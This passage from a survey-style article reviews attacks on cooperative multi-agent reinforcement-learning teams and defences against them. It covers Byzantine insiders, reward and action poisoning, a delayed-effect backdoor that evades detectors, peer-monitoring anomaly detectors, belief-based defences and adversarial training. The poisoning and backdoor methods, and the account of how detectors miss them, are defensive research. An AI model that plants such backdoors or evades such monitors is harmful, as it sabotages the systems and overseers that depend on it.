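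To avoid this, for any two groups in the network, at least one must contain a member that hears from enough members outside its group. With $F$ possible insiders, $2F+1$ outside links are enough. At most $F$ of them lead to insiders, so at least $F+1$ lead to honest members. If those honest members all hold higher values than the group, trimming removes at most $F$ of their values, and at least one remains. With one possible insider, three outside links are enough, but a team spread along a corridor may not have them.

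Like the median, trimming can discard a correct value that only one member holds, such as the estimate of the only robot that works in the aisle where shelves tip over. The others can't check that estimate because rewards are private. For this kind of reason, Figura and colleagues considered it unclear whether the theory of resilient averaging would carry over to reinforcement learning. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) sought a version with a proof.

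### Overriding actions and rewards together

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies a much stronger attacker, one that stands between the whole team and its environment. This attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can change any member's action before it takes effect or any reward before it arrives. It tries to make the members learn a policy of its choice while interfering less and less, so that its total interference grows more slowly than the number of steps.

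An attacker that changes only the members' actions can fail. In one example, two members each receive a reward of 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect, but changing actions only swaps one of these outcomes for another. Mutual defection already gives the lowest reward, so the attacker can't make cooperation look worse than defection. To make defection look better, it would have to keep secretly turning some defections into cooperation indefinitely.

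Changing only rewards can fail too, because the attacker can't control what happens next. In another example, the game has two steps and the attacker again wants both members to defect throughout. If both defect at the first step, they receive 0.2 and can expect 0.18 at the second. Any other choice at the first step leads to an expected 0.82 at the second, so it remains better even if the attacker cuts its first reward to 0. This assumes rewards must stay in their normal range of 0 to 1. An attacker who could impose huge penalties would succeed, but the penalties would be easy to notice.

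Liu and Lai therefore combine action and reward manipulation. The attacker does nothing when a member chooses the target action, but otherwise substitutes the target action and sets the reward to 0. Every choice then leads to the same next state, but only choosing the target action can earn a reward.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the environment works or which algorithm the team uses. It only needs the target policy to earn some reward, and the members to be good learners. The measure of learning here is regret, the reward a member has lost compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If each of $m$ members has regret of at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$ over $T$ steps, and the target action always pays at least $R_{\min}$ on average, then the expected number of times members depart from the target is at most

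$$\frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

For two members with a regret of 1,000 over a million steps and a minimum reward of 0.5, this gives 4,000 departures from the attacker's policy in two million choices. A team that learns faster has less regret, so it adopts the attacker's policy sooner.

In a simulation of the two-step game over ten million episodes, interference levelled off under the combined attack but grew steadily when the attacker changed only actions or only rewards. Liu and Lai also tested an attacker that has a goal but doesn't know which policy would achieve it. This attacker explores by overriding everything for a while, then runs the combined attack. In a simulation with three can-collecting robots, where the goal was to raise one robot's reward or lower the other two's, it did nearly as well as an attacker that knew the target policy from the start.

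These experiments are tiny, with at most three members and eight states. The attacker also controls every member's actions and rewards throughout training, which is far more access than an insider with one robot would have.

### Poisoning through one member

An attacker may not need to reach every agent. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* proves that corrupting one agent's observed rewards can make the whole group converge away from the game's equilibrium, again with total interference that grows more slowly than time. The proof covers a class of games with a single equilibrium, in which agents pursue their own rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to teams.

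*One4All* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to cooperative teams. As *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes it, the attacker secretly alters either the observations or the reward function of one member. Andam and colleagues class the attack as black-box, although the attacker sees observations, actions and rewards. According to Fang and colleagues, the trigger is based on distance. When the distance condition is met, the poisoned member takes an action the attacker specified, and the team fails its task. Fang and colleagues object that *One4All* ignores how members influence one another, which can let honest teammates weaken the effect of one bad member.

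Several insiders can also split a backdoor among themselves. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack In Decentralized Reinforcement Learning With Theoretical Guarantee*, each malicious member hides one component of the backdoor in a policy that it shares with the other members. An honest member that learns from all of these policies ends up with the complete backdoor in its own policy, but anyone who inspects a single shared policy finds only one component.

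### A backdoor with a delayed effect

The most detailed recent results come from Fang and colleagues, who started with a fully trained team, froze all members but one, and retrained that one to carry a backdoor. The trigger is a short sequence of moves by an enemy unit at particular positions near the backdoored member. On the StarCraft map 8m, the sequence lasts five steps. The member misbehaves for the next 20 steps, then returns to normal.

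During those steps, the retrained member earns reward when its teammates' next observations resemble those recorded at the team's worst moments, and also when their next actions differ from what they would otherwise have been. To measure that difference, the attacker runs each step twice from the same state, once with the member's normal action and once with the harmful one. The attacker therefore needs a simulator it can rewind and working copies of the teammates.

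The table shows the share of games won before the attack, after the attacker has planted the backdoor, and when the trigger appears.

| Map | Algorithm | Original team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
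| | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

Once triggered, the member left the fight but stayed within sight. Some teammates moved to bad positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire. This suggests that the backdoored member misled the others as well as leaving the fight, but Fang and colleagues didn't compare it with a member that stands idle or acts at random after the trigger. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on 2s3z, also with QMIX, a Stalker acting at random had already cut the team's win rate to 3.4%, although it misbehaved for the whole game.

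In a test with VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the members' values, briefly disturbing teammates was not enough to defeat the team. The trigger reduced the win rate by 16.4% when the attacker rewarded the member only for changing its teammates' next actions, by 84.4% when it rewarded the member only for pushing them towards failure, and by 96.7% when it used both rewards.

The delay also helps to hide the backdoor. Two detection methods that look for unusual activity inside the network couldn't separate 950 poisoned samples from 28,000 clean ones. A third, BIRD, which searches for inputs that cause a sudden drop in reward, found the backdoor in only two of nine combinations of map and algorithm. All three look for harm at the moment the trigger appears, when the backdoored member is still behaving normally.

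The drop in ordinary performance is a possible warning sign. With QMIX on 8m, the backdoored team's win rate was 3.3 percentage points lower without the trigger. An owner who still had the original team could detect a difference of that size by playing several hundred games with each version. A company that paid a contractor to train the team from scratch would have nothing to compare it with.

### How often is training open?

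Andam and colleagues object that interfering with training isn't always feasible, and argue that teams are probably more vulnerable once deployed. This objection is strong when one company trains the team on its own machines and then freezes it. Someone who could override every action and reward during that training, as Liu and Lai assume, could probably replace the finished policies instead.

The objection is weaker for consensus-based learning among several owners. The insider needs only its existing place in the team, and it attacks by not following the averaging rule. It is unclear whether anyone runs such a team, a question that matters most for communication networks that keep learning while in operation.

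Backdoors avoid much of the objection because the attacker can do the work elsewhere. A contractor gets the necessary access from the customer. A participant who supplies one tampered team member also needs the teammates' policies, but many teams run copies of a single network, so the participant's own copy may be enough. Digital signatures on the finished weights would stop someone from swapping them on the way to the robots, but the signatures would also cover any backdoor the contractor planted before signing.

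## Can a team find the compromised member, or do without finding it?

When a team's return falls, the operator still has to work out which member to take out of service. The reward doesn't help, because every member receives the same one. If one of three robots keeps spoiling their joint lift, all three record the same zeros. Self-checks don't help much either, since an attacker who controls a robot also controls what it reports. The remaining option is to use what its teammates observe it doing.

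### Members that watch one another

Kazari, Shereen and Dán built a detector on this idea in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Each member has one small neural network per teammate, which uses the member's observations so far to predict how likely that teammate is to choose each possible action. The researchers train these networks after the team has finished learning, on 20,000 runs without any attack. The detector judges a teammate only by its actions, so it applies to attacks that distort the teammate's sensors as well as attacks that control its actions directly.

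The member then compares the predictions with what the teammate does. Let $p_l(a)$ be the predicted probability of action $a$ at step $l$, and $a_l$ the action the teammate took. The normality score over the last $w$ steps is

$$c_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \log \frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)}.$$

A teammate that always takes the most likely action scores 0, and each less likely action lowers the score. When the score falls below a threshold, the member raises an alarm.

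Dividing by the highest probability keeps the predictor's own uncertainty from counting against a teammate. Suppose a robot expects its partner to lift with probability 0.7, move with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.1. If the partner waits, that step contributes log(0.1/0.7), or about −1.95. Early in a run, when the partner's actions are harder to predict, the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and waiting would contribute only about −0.29.

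Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks, with one victim in each team. One attack replaced the victim's actions with those that hurt the team most, and the other was Lin and colleagues' two-step attack on observations. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

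| Task | Team size | Attack on actions | Attack on observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Hunting | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

Detection was also fast in StarCraft. On MMM, where a battle can last 150 steps, the alarm came after fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the battle, detection took around 20 steps or fewer, because the score's average still included the earlier normal steps. Detection took up a larger share of the run in the hunting task, where a run lasts only 25 steps. The hunters have just five actions, all about equally likely at the start, so no action looks strange then. A StarCraft unit has more than ten actions, and the predictor can often rule some of them out.

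A detector with an AUC close to 1 can still raise many false alarms in daily use. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of normal runs trigger an alarm, and an attacker interferes with one run in 10,000. Even if the detector catches every attack, the operator will investigate about 100 false alarms for each real one. A warehouse that changes its floor layout might get more false alarms, since the predictors learned normal behaviour on the old layout.

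An insider that knows about the detector can limit its deviation to avoid an alarm. In StarCraft and in hunting, this also limited the damage, so the detector protected the team even when it raised no alarm. In foraging, however, Kazari and colleagues found an attack that did as much harm as an unrestricted one, and the detector caught it in only about a fifth of runs.

One proposed explanation is that the members' observations have too little in common for one to predict another's behaviour. Another is that the task demands such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it. The two shelf-lifting robots have the second problem, because a partner that lifts one step late looks almost normal but still makes the shelf tip.

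The tests also did not let the compromised member accuse anyone, as it could in a real team, and they counted an alarm from any honest member as a detection. If two robots accuse each other, nobody can tell from the accusations alone which is lying. A larger team can require more accusers than the number of insiders it expects, but then several members must be able to observe the culprit. If the members must also agree on a verdict by exchanging unsigned messages, the Byzantine agreement bound limits how many liars they can tolerate.

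### A hundred traffic lights

If every member monitors every other with a separate predictor, a team of ten needs 90 predictors and a team of 100 needs 9,900. BARD-MARL, a detector Murimi published in 2026, avoids this by comparing all members at once after a run has ended. In the tests, each member controls the traffic lights at one junction of a simulated street grid. The members had already learned to cooperate through BayesG, a method in which each member also learns which neighbours' information to use.

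The detector uses two kinds of evidence, the first of which is each light's behaviour. The detector sorts the lights' observations into eight typical traffic situations, then builds a graph for each light. Each point in the graph is a combination of a situation and an action, and an arrow connects each point to the one that followed it. A light that responds to traffic will move among many points, while one stuck on a single phase can reach at most eight. The detector summarises each graph in numbers such as its size, its density and how predictable the moves are, and adds statistics such as how often the light repeats its most common action.

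The second kind of evidence comes from the communication. BayesG gives each link between neighbours a probability $q$ of being open, and it starts from the expectation that $q$ is 0.2. The detector measures how far a link has moved from this expectation by

$$q \log\frac{q}{0.2} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.8},$$

which is 0 for a link that stays at 0.2 and 0.83 for one that rises to 0.8. It adds up the values for a light's links and averages them over the run.

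Murimi combines the evidence using an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a set of items at random, one feature at a time. An unusual item tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so the number of splits measures how unusual it is. One version of BARD-MARL runs the forest on the behaviour alone, then averages the result with the communication evidence to give each light a trust score. A second version has no trust score and runs a single isolation forest on all the features.

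The best results came from the second version, on a 10-by-10 grid of lights with ten compromised. It reached an AUC-ROC of 0.982, both when the compromised lights each stuck to one phase and when they coordinated on the same phase. Here the score compares lights instead of runs. Of the 900 possible pairs of one compromised and one honest light, the detector ranked the compromised light as more suspicious in about 884.

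The remaining 16 pairs matter more than they seem to. Murimi gave the detector the number of compromised lights, and it flagged that many from the top of its ranking. On average, 7.6 of the ten flagged lights were compromised in the first attack and 7.8 in the second. An operator who switched off all ten would have lost about two honest lights and left about two compromised ones running. An operator who didn't know the true number would also have to guess how many to switch off.

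The next table shows how much the detectors' results depend on the attack. Besides the two attacks on actions, Murimi tested one that inverted the queue lengths compromised lights observed and another that added random noise to their sensors. Each figure is an average over tests with 10%, 20% and 30% of the lights compromised. The last detector in each group looks for statistically unusual observations.

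| Lights | Detector | One fixed phase | Coordinated phase | Inverted queues | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | All features | 0.592 | 0.607 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| | Behaviour only | 0.584 | 0.602 | 0.589 | 0.541 |
| | Communication only | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.719 | 0.538 |
| | Unusual observations | 0.337 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 0.511 |
| 100 | All features | 0.905 | 0.889 | 0.571 | 0.541 |
| | Behaviour only | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.503 | 0.524 |
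| | Communication only | 0.340 | 0.341 | 0.331 | 0.348 |
| | Unusual observations | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.628 | 0.607 |

On the large grid, nearly all of the detector's success against the two attacks on actions came from evidence about behaviour, and adding the communication evidence raised the figures by only about 0.01. Against the two attacks on sensors, the full detector was barely better than guessing and worse than the simple check for unusual observations. Detection also got worse as more lights turned hostile, which the averages don't show. With 10% compromised the figure was 0.982, so the tests with 20% and 30% must have averaged about 0.87 for the fixed phase and 0.84 for the coordinated one. An isolation forest looks for rare items, and hostile lights become less rare as their share grows.

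Communication alone often scored well below 0.5, which is worse than guessing at random. On the large grid, it ranked compromised lights as more trustworthy than honest ones about two times in three. Reversing the ranking would fix this, but on the small grid the ranking did better than chance without being reversed when the attacker inverted the queues. An operator who doesn't know which attack is under way can't know whether to reverse it. The trust-score version has the same problem. It was the best detector of inverted queues on the small grid, at 0.752, but fell to 0.388 on the large one.

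Murimi also tried ranking the lights by their reward. This ranking scored exactly 0.5 in every test, as expected if all the lights receive the same reward.

After finding a compromised light, the team must still limit the damage it does. Murimi tried cutting the communication links to flagged lights without retraining the others. The results missed the success criteria set in advance, and in one test with sensor noise the traffic became significantly worse. Honest lights had learned to rely on their neighbours' messages, and cutting a link to a wrongly flagged neighbour removes good information. A hostile light also still holds up cars at its own junction after its links are cut.

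### An insider that changes sides

Murimi's compromised lights misbehave for the whole run. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning*, consider an insider with a private aim that cooperates for a while and later turns selfish or hostile. In one of their examples, a driver committing insurance fraud slows down to let another car change lanes, then speeds up and hits it so that the merging driver gets the blame. In another, a person helping a robot carry something heavy gradually leaves more of the weight to the robot, only to save energy.

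Xu and colleagues study a setting with just two players, an insider and an honest decision maker, so there is no need to work out who the insider is. The decision maker doesn't know what the insider wants or when it will change its behaviour. The researchers model the insider as weighing its private aim against the risk of departing from its expected role. The decision maker treats the insider's behaviour as part of the environment's dynamics and relearns its own best response at regular intervals, without trying to identify the insider's aim.

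While the insider keeps to behaviour $j$, the system follows

$$\dot{x} = A_j x + B u + d_j,$$

where $x$ is the state, such as the gap between two cars and their speeds, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, and $u$ is the decision maker's control. The insider's behaviour is hidden in $A_j$ and $d_j$, and both are unknown. The constant $d_j$ would bias the learning, so the decision maker works with the difference between the present state and the state a moment earlier. The same $d_j$ appears in the equation for both moments, and subtraction removes it. A further term in the controller adds up any remaining error in the gap, so that a car that stays slightly too close keeps getting a stronger correction.

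In each learning phase, the decision maker adds small test movements to its normal control and records how the system responds. It then calculates how well its current controller would perform in the long run, derives a better one, and repeats both steps on the same recording until the controller stops changing. This is called off-policy learning because the data come from a different controller than the ones being evaluated. The decision maker then uses the new controller until the next phase.

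Xu and colleagues prove that this works if learning happens often enough. Let $\omega$ be the shortest time for which the insider keeps to one behaviour, $\zeta$ the longest time a learning phase takes, and $\Delta T$ the pause between phases. The condition is

$$\Delta T < \omega - \frac{\ln(2\nu)}{\gamma} - 2\zeta,$$

where the middle term allows the system time to settle. It depends on how quickly the system settles, $\gamma$, and on how different the behaviours are, $\nu$. The learning time counts twice because the insider may switch in the middle of a phase. The recording then mixes two behaviours, and the decision maker needs a second, clean one. If the insider keeps each behaviour for at least 24 seconds, settling takes 5 and a learning phase takes 2, the pause must be shorter than 15 seconds.

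The proof also assumes that both players see the full state, the system is linear, the insider responds linearly to the state, and the number of switches is finite. The decision maker must start with a controller that keeps the system stable, and each switch must change the system so little that the controller in use before the switch still keeps it stable afterwards. Some of these assumptions are reasonable for two cars on a motorway over a short time. The last is harder to accept because it excludes the sudden turn that a driver who wants a collision would make.

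In the simulation, the leading car was meant to stay 73 metres ahead of a car whose driver switched every 24 seconds among one cooperative and two hostile behaviours. When the leading car kept treating that driver as cooperative, the gap became unsafe and in extreme cases shrank to zero. The learned controller kept a safe distance. With pauses of 8 or 10 seconds between learning phases, some recordings mixed two behaviours, and the gap then swung more widely until the next recording of a single behaviour corrected it.

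The theorem guarantees that the system stays within some distance of its target, and this distance grows with the change in the target from one behaviour to the next. It doesn't guarantee that the cars never collide. The model also assumes that the insider works out its response to the controller the decision maker used while it still trusted the insider. The insider keeps to that response until the next switch, even though the decision maker has since changed its own driving, which a human driver would notice. Xu and colleagues leave teams of more than two to future work. In a larger team, the decision maker would again have to find out whose behaviour had changed.

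### Acting on a belief

A member can act without being certain whether a teammate is compromised, and *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) bases a defence on this.

Each member keeps a running estimate of how likely each teammate is to be compromised and uses these estimates to choose its actions. Several of these researchers also designed adversarial minority influence.

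The approach comes from Bayesian games, in which players don't know one another's types. Here a member's type is 0 if it cooperates and 1 if an attacker replaces its actions. Types are drawn at random at the start of each run and then stay fixed. Each member begins with prior probabilities for the types and updates them from what it observes.

Suppose a robot assigns a 10% probability to an attacker having hijacked its partner. When both robots are at the shelf, there is a 10% chance that an honest partner will wait instead of lifting, and a 90% chance that a hijacked one will. Each wait therefore multiplies the odds of a hijack by nine. The odds start at 1 to 9, become 1 to 1 after the first wait and reach 9 to 1 after the second, so the robot's estimate rises from 10% to 50% to 90%.

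Suppose that staying with an honest partner is worth 1, staying with a hijacked one is worth 0, and leaving to do a job alone is worth 0.4. The robot should leave once its belief that the partner is hijacked passes 60%, so it stays after one wait and leaves after two. A robot that relied on the prior for the whole run would expect 0.9 from staying and would never leave. A robot trained to treat every partner as hostile would always take the 0.4, even with an honest partner. Li and colleagues argue that earlier defences made one of these two mistakes.

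Members can't do this calculation exactly, because it requires knowing the policies of their teammates and the attacker. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate the types from what a member has observed and done. They correct its estimates using the true types, which are known during training. The members' policies take the estimate as an input and undergo a form of adversarial training, in which they learn alongside a simulated insider that adapts faster than they do. The policies no longer change once deployed.

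The researchers prove that, as time goes to infinity, acting on the updated belief does at least as well against the worst insider as acting on the prior, because the belief converges to the truth. But StarCraft battles are short, and the belief changes only if the insider behaves differently from an honest member. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how useful the method is than the proof.

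The experiments covered a small matrix game, a foraging task with four members, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. The researchers compared the method with five others, including standard MAPPO and a version of their method without the belief, and with an ideal team trained to always know who was compromised. Against a learned insider, the team with beliefs did about as well as the ideal team and came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three tasks. It did about as well as MAPPO when there was no attack. Averaged over a wider range of threats, including random teammates and distorted observations, it beat the other methods by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft.

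In the StarCraft recordings, teams trained with MADDPG followed the insider when it walked away, leaving one marine to face three enemies. In the team without beliefs, the insider once stepped forward as if to help. Two wounded marines fell back, apparently expecting it to cover them, and the enemy killed an even weaker third marine. Members with beliefs ignored such moves, rotated their wounded out of range and concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time.

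The battle suits the method because, with one of four marines compromised, the three honest ones still face only three enemies and can win without the insider. In an even battle such as 2s3z, the honest units would be outnumbered even if they knew which unit was the insider. The experiments also assume exactly one insider, which stays the same throughout a run. Li and colleagues regard multiple insiders and intermittent attacks as straightforward extensions, but they didn't test them.

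### When the insider sees the plan

In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, published in August 2026, Ximing Sun and Yue Wang consider a hidden coalition that sees the central planner's instructions before it acts. They also work out what changes when the coalition can't see those instructions.

A small matching game shows it. Two robots must each choose gate 0 or gate 1 at the same moment, and the team earns 1 if they choose the same gate and 0 if they don't. An attacker has hijacked the second robot. (Sun and Wang use the mirror image, which pays when the choices differ.)

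Suppose first that the attacker is blind, meaning it knows how the honest robot chooses but not what it chose this time. If the honest robot always takes gate 0, the attacker sends its robot to gate 1 and the team earns nothing. If the honest robot takes gate 0 with probability $p$, the attacker picks the gate the honest robot is less likely to take, and the team earns the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ on average. The honest robot does best with $p = 0.5$, which guarantees the team an average of 0.5 whatever the attacker does.

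An attacker who sees the choice before moving can always take the other gate. The team then earns 0, whether the honest robot tossed a coin or not. If $r(a,u)$ is the reward when the honest robot chooses $a$ and the hijacked one chooses $u$, the most that the team can guarantee in the two cases is

$$\text{blind: } \max_p \min_u \sum_a p(a)\, r(a,u), \qquad \text{sees the plan: } \max_p \sum_a p(a) \min_u r(a,u).$$

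The blind attacker has to find one $u$ that works against every choice the honest robot might make, while the attacker who sees the plan picks a separate $u$ for each choice. In the theory of robust decisions, the first problem is called s-rectangular because the attacker's options are linked across actions within a state $s$. The second is called (s,a)-rectangular because the options are independent for each state and action.

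A team can therefore gain security by hiding its plans, but the matching game shows that this can also make honest robots coordinate less well. Suppose the planner tosses a coin and secretly tells both robots which gate to take. The hijacked robot still knows its partner's gate, because both received the same instruction. To hide its choice from the attacker, the honest robot has to toss its own coin and tell nobody, but it would then match an honest partner only half the time instead of always. In this game, the team can't have both the guarantee of 0.5 and perfect cooperation when neither robot is hijacked.

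Many tasks are less extreme, and teams whose members decide separately have no joint plan for an insider to read. But if their policies involve no randomness, an insider who knows those policies and sees what the members see can still predict their actions. Li and colleagues also assume that honest members and the insider act simultaneously, and they too conclude that the best policies may have to be random.

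### What a clean record can hide

Sun and Wang then ask whether a team can learn to be safe while it works, without finding out who is compromised. Their learner sees the planned actions, the state and the reward, but not which members are compromised, which actions they replaced, or what the team actually did.

For a policy $\pi$, let $W(\pi)$ be the return it would earn against the worst possible replacements, and $v^*$ the highest value of $W$ that any policy can reach. Over $K$ runs with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the security regret is the total of $v^* - W(\pi_k)$. It measures how exposed the team was, whether or not anyone took advantage. If $m_k$ is the return the team could expect in run $k$ given what the attacker really did, then

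$$\sum_{k}\bigl(v^* - W(\pi_k)\bigr) = \sum_{k}\bigl(v^* - m_k\bigr) + \sum_{k}\bigl(m_k - W(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

The first sum on the right is the return regret for the attacks that took place. The second is the response gap, which measures how much the attacker held back. The gap is zero if the attacker always does its worst and large if it behaves well for months, but the team can't tell from its records how large it is.

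Sun and Wang prove this with a small example, adapted here to the warehouse. An honest robot carries shelves through aisle 0 or aisle 1. A hijacked robot can either stay out of the way or block an aisle, but it can reach only one of the two, and the team doesn't know which. A policy that always used the other aisle would deliver every shelf whatever the hijacked robot did, so $v^*$ is 1.

Suppose the hijacked robot stays out of the way for 100 runs. Every shelf arrives, whichever aisle the honest robot takes, so the return regret is zero. If the honest robot used aisle 0 in 60 runs and aisle 1 in 40, it was exposed 40 times if aisle 0 is the safe one and 60 times if aisle 1 is. The two counts add up to 100 however the runs are split between the aisles, so in one of the two possible warehouses the honest robot was exposed in at least half the runs. Both warehouses produce identical records,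 so no learning method can tell them apart. The result holds even if the team knows which robot is hijacked, as long as the team has to keep working with that robot.

A long record of good returns doesn't prove that a team is safe from an attacker who has held back. Learning to work with a mildly harmful insider doesn't prove it either, because the team has learned to handle only mild harm.

Sun and Wang offer a learning method for the other part of the problem, and it never identifies the insiders. Its expected security regret, apart from the response gap, grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. If the attacker does its worst every time, the team's average exposure per run therefore shrinks towards zero, and the bound on that average halves with about four times as many runs.

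This result is theoretical and far from practical use. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of joint actions, and ten members with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. Even for two members with two actions each, two states and two steps per run, the bound is too loose to be useful until about 100 million runs. Actual learning might be much faster than this worst-case bound suggests. But each run also requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, and Sun and Wang assume a solver exists without showing that one could run in reasonable time.

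The warehouse operator has an easier option, which is to stage one blockade. If a shelf in aisle 0 gets stuck, aisle 1 is the safe one. A larger system has far too many possible attacks to stage by hand, so designers have a simulated insider search for the harmful ones while the team trains against it.

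## Does training against one attack protect against others?

In adversarial training, a simulated attacker disrupts the team while it learns, so that the team meets hostile behaviour before deployment. The designers look for team policies $\pi$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{A}}\ J(\pi, \nu),$$

where $J$ is the team's expected return, $\nu$ is an attacker, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attackers the designers allow. The inner part finds the attacker that does the most harm to given policies. The outer part picks the policies that keep the highest return against their own worst attacker.

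The answer depends on which attackers $\mathcal{A}$ contains. Suppose a robot can coordinate with its partner either by watching it or by following a timetable. Watching earns 0.8 if an attacker delays the partner, but only 0.2 if an attacker distorts the robot's camera. The timetable earns 0.3 under delays and 0.6 with a distorted camera. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the delaying attacker, the robot learns to watch its partner, so it depends on the camera that the other attacker would distort. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains both attackers, watching guarantees 0.2 and the timetable guarantees 0.3, so the robot learns to follow the timetable. When designers choose $\mathcal{A}$, they decide in advance what an attacker can change, how many team members it can affect, and how often and how strongly it can act.

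No training method can search every attacker in a large set, so most train the team against one attacker or against attackers built by a rule. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a team's problem against a fixed attacker is equivalent to an ordinary Dec-POMDP with the attack built into its transitions, observations and rewards. Standard algorithms such as QMIX can therefore train the team without being modified, but they learn a good policy only for that altered environment.

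### From one attacker to many

Minimax MADDPG, published in 2019, applied max-min training to teams that learn with MADDPG. Agents trained this way learn to withstand small disturbances spread across the team, but *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that they fail when a large disturbance hits one member.

A team that trains against a single attacker can also overfit to that attacker's behavior. Later methods therefore used populations of attackers. RAP draws an attacker at random from a group for each run. ROMANCE evolves attackers over many generations and rewards them for doing harm and for differing from one another. Each of ROMANCE's attackers still targets one team member at a time, with no connection between successive attacks.

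*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds that connection. The attacker forces one randomly chosen member to take the action to which the team's value network assigns the lowest value. It then estimates how the other members' action values would shift to make up for the loss, and picks those whose values shift most as the likely helpers. For the next three steps, it forces harmful actions on them too. In a StarCraft battle, the helpers might be units that step forward to shield a wounded one.

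A transformer trained on past games predicts the next few steps, and the attacker tends to start where the predicted total drop in value is largest. The attacker needs the team's value network and the full state, both of which the designers have in their own simulator.

The researchers trained QMIX teams against different attackers and tested them on six SMAC maps. The table shows the average share of games won.

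| Team trained against | No attack | Random actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random actions | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| One learned attacker | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Random draws from a population (RAP) | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

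Training against a population of attackers helped against attackers of the kind it contained. Against Wolfpack, though, none of the teams with learned attackers did as well as the team trained against random actions. The Wolfpack-trained team won most often in every test condition, including the two attacks it had not trained on. In one recorded game on 2s3z, its unaffected units moved in to protect the units under attack, and the team won.

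Choosing the first victim at random also produced better teams than choosing the member whose loss would hurt the team most. The researchers attribute this to variety. When they made the attacker focus too much on the most damaging moments, the team became weaker against attacks at other times.

### A simulated attacker that pays for each fault

In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) study malfunctions, such as a stuck motor or a corrupted controller. They argue that training against an attacker that acts at every step makes a team too cautious. In their method, MARTA, a program called the Switcher chooses at each step whether a member should fail and which one. A second program, the Adversary, then makes the failing member act either randomly or in the way that does the most damage.

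The Switcher pays a cost $c$ for every fault. It learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(R_t + c\,f_t\right)\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $f_t$ is 1 if the Switcher causes a fault at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $c$ is 0.1. If stopping a robot on an empty stretch of floor lowers the team's expected return by 0.02, the Switcher leaves it alone. If stopping it during the lift costs the team 0.8, the Switcher acts. With $c$ near zero it can profitably interfere almost everywhere, which brings back the cautious teams. Designers who find $c$ hard to choose can instead give the Switcher a fixed number of faults.

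Mguni and colleagues prove that this contest has a single max-min value and that a simplified version of the learning algorithm reaches it. The proof covers values stored in tables or built from linear formulas, and they say it doesn't extend directly to deep networks.

The MARTA experiments used teams of four to six at a simulated road junction and teams of four in food gathering and in a chase. They also included two battles from SMACv2, a version of SMAC with random unit types and starting positions. Compared with QMIX alone, adding MARTA raised the final return under faults by 11.1% at the junction, 44.6% in food gathering and 21.4% in the chase. In the battles, the gain was 114.9% with three marines and 9.3% with eight. These percentages are relative to QMIX's own score, so a low starting point can make them look large. The larger gain with three marines is consistent with a small team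 suffering more from one failure and having more to gain from preparing for it.

At the junction, the Switcher concentrated its faults where cars cross, enter or leave. In the chase, the team did much better when the Switcher learned when to cause faults than when faults came at random, and MARTA also outperformed minimax MADDPG.

The most direct evidence on unfamiliar faults comes from comparing MARTA with Li and colleagues' belief-based policies, which were trained to estimate which teammate is compromised. The two methods did about equally well when one fixed member failed in both training and testing. When any member could fail at any step during testing, MARTA did better in all four environments. The belief-based policies rely on the compromised member staying the same throughout a run, which this second test did not guarantee.

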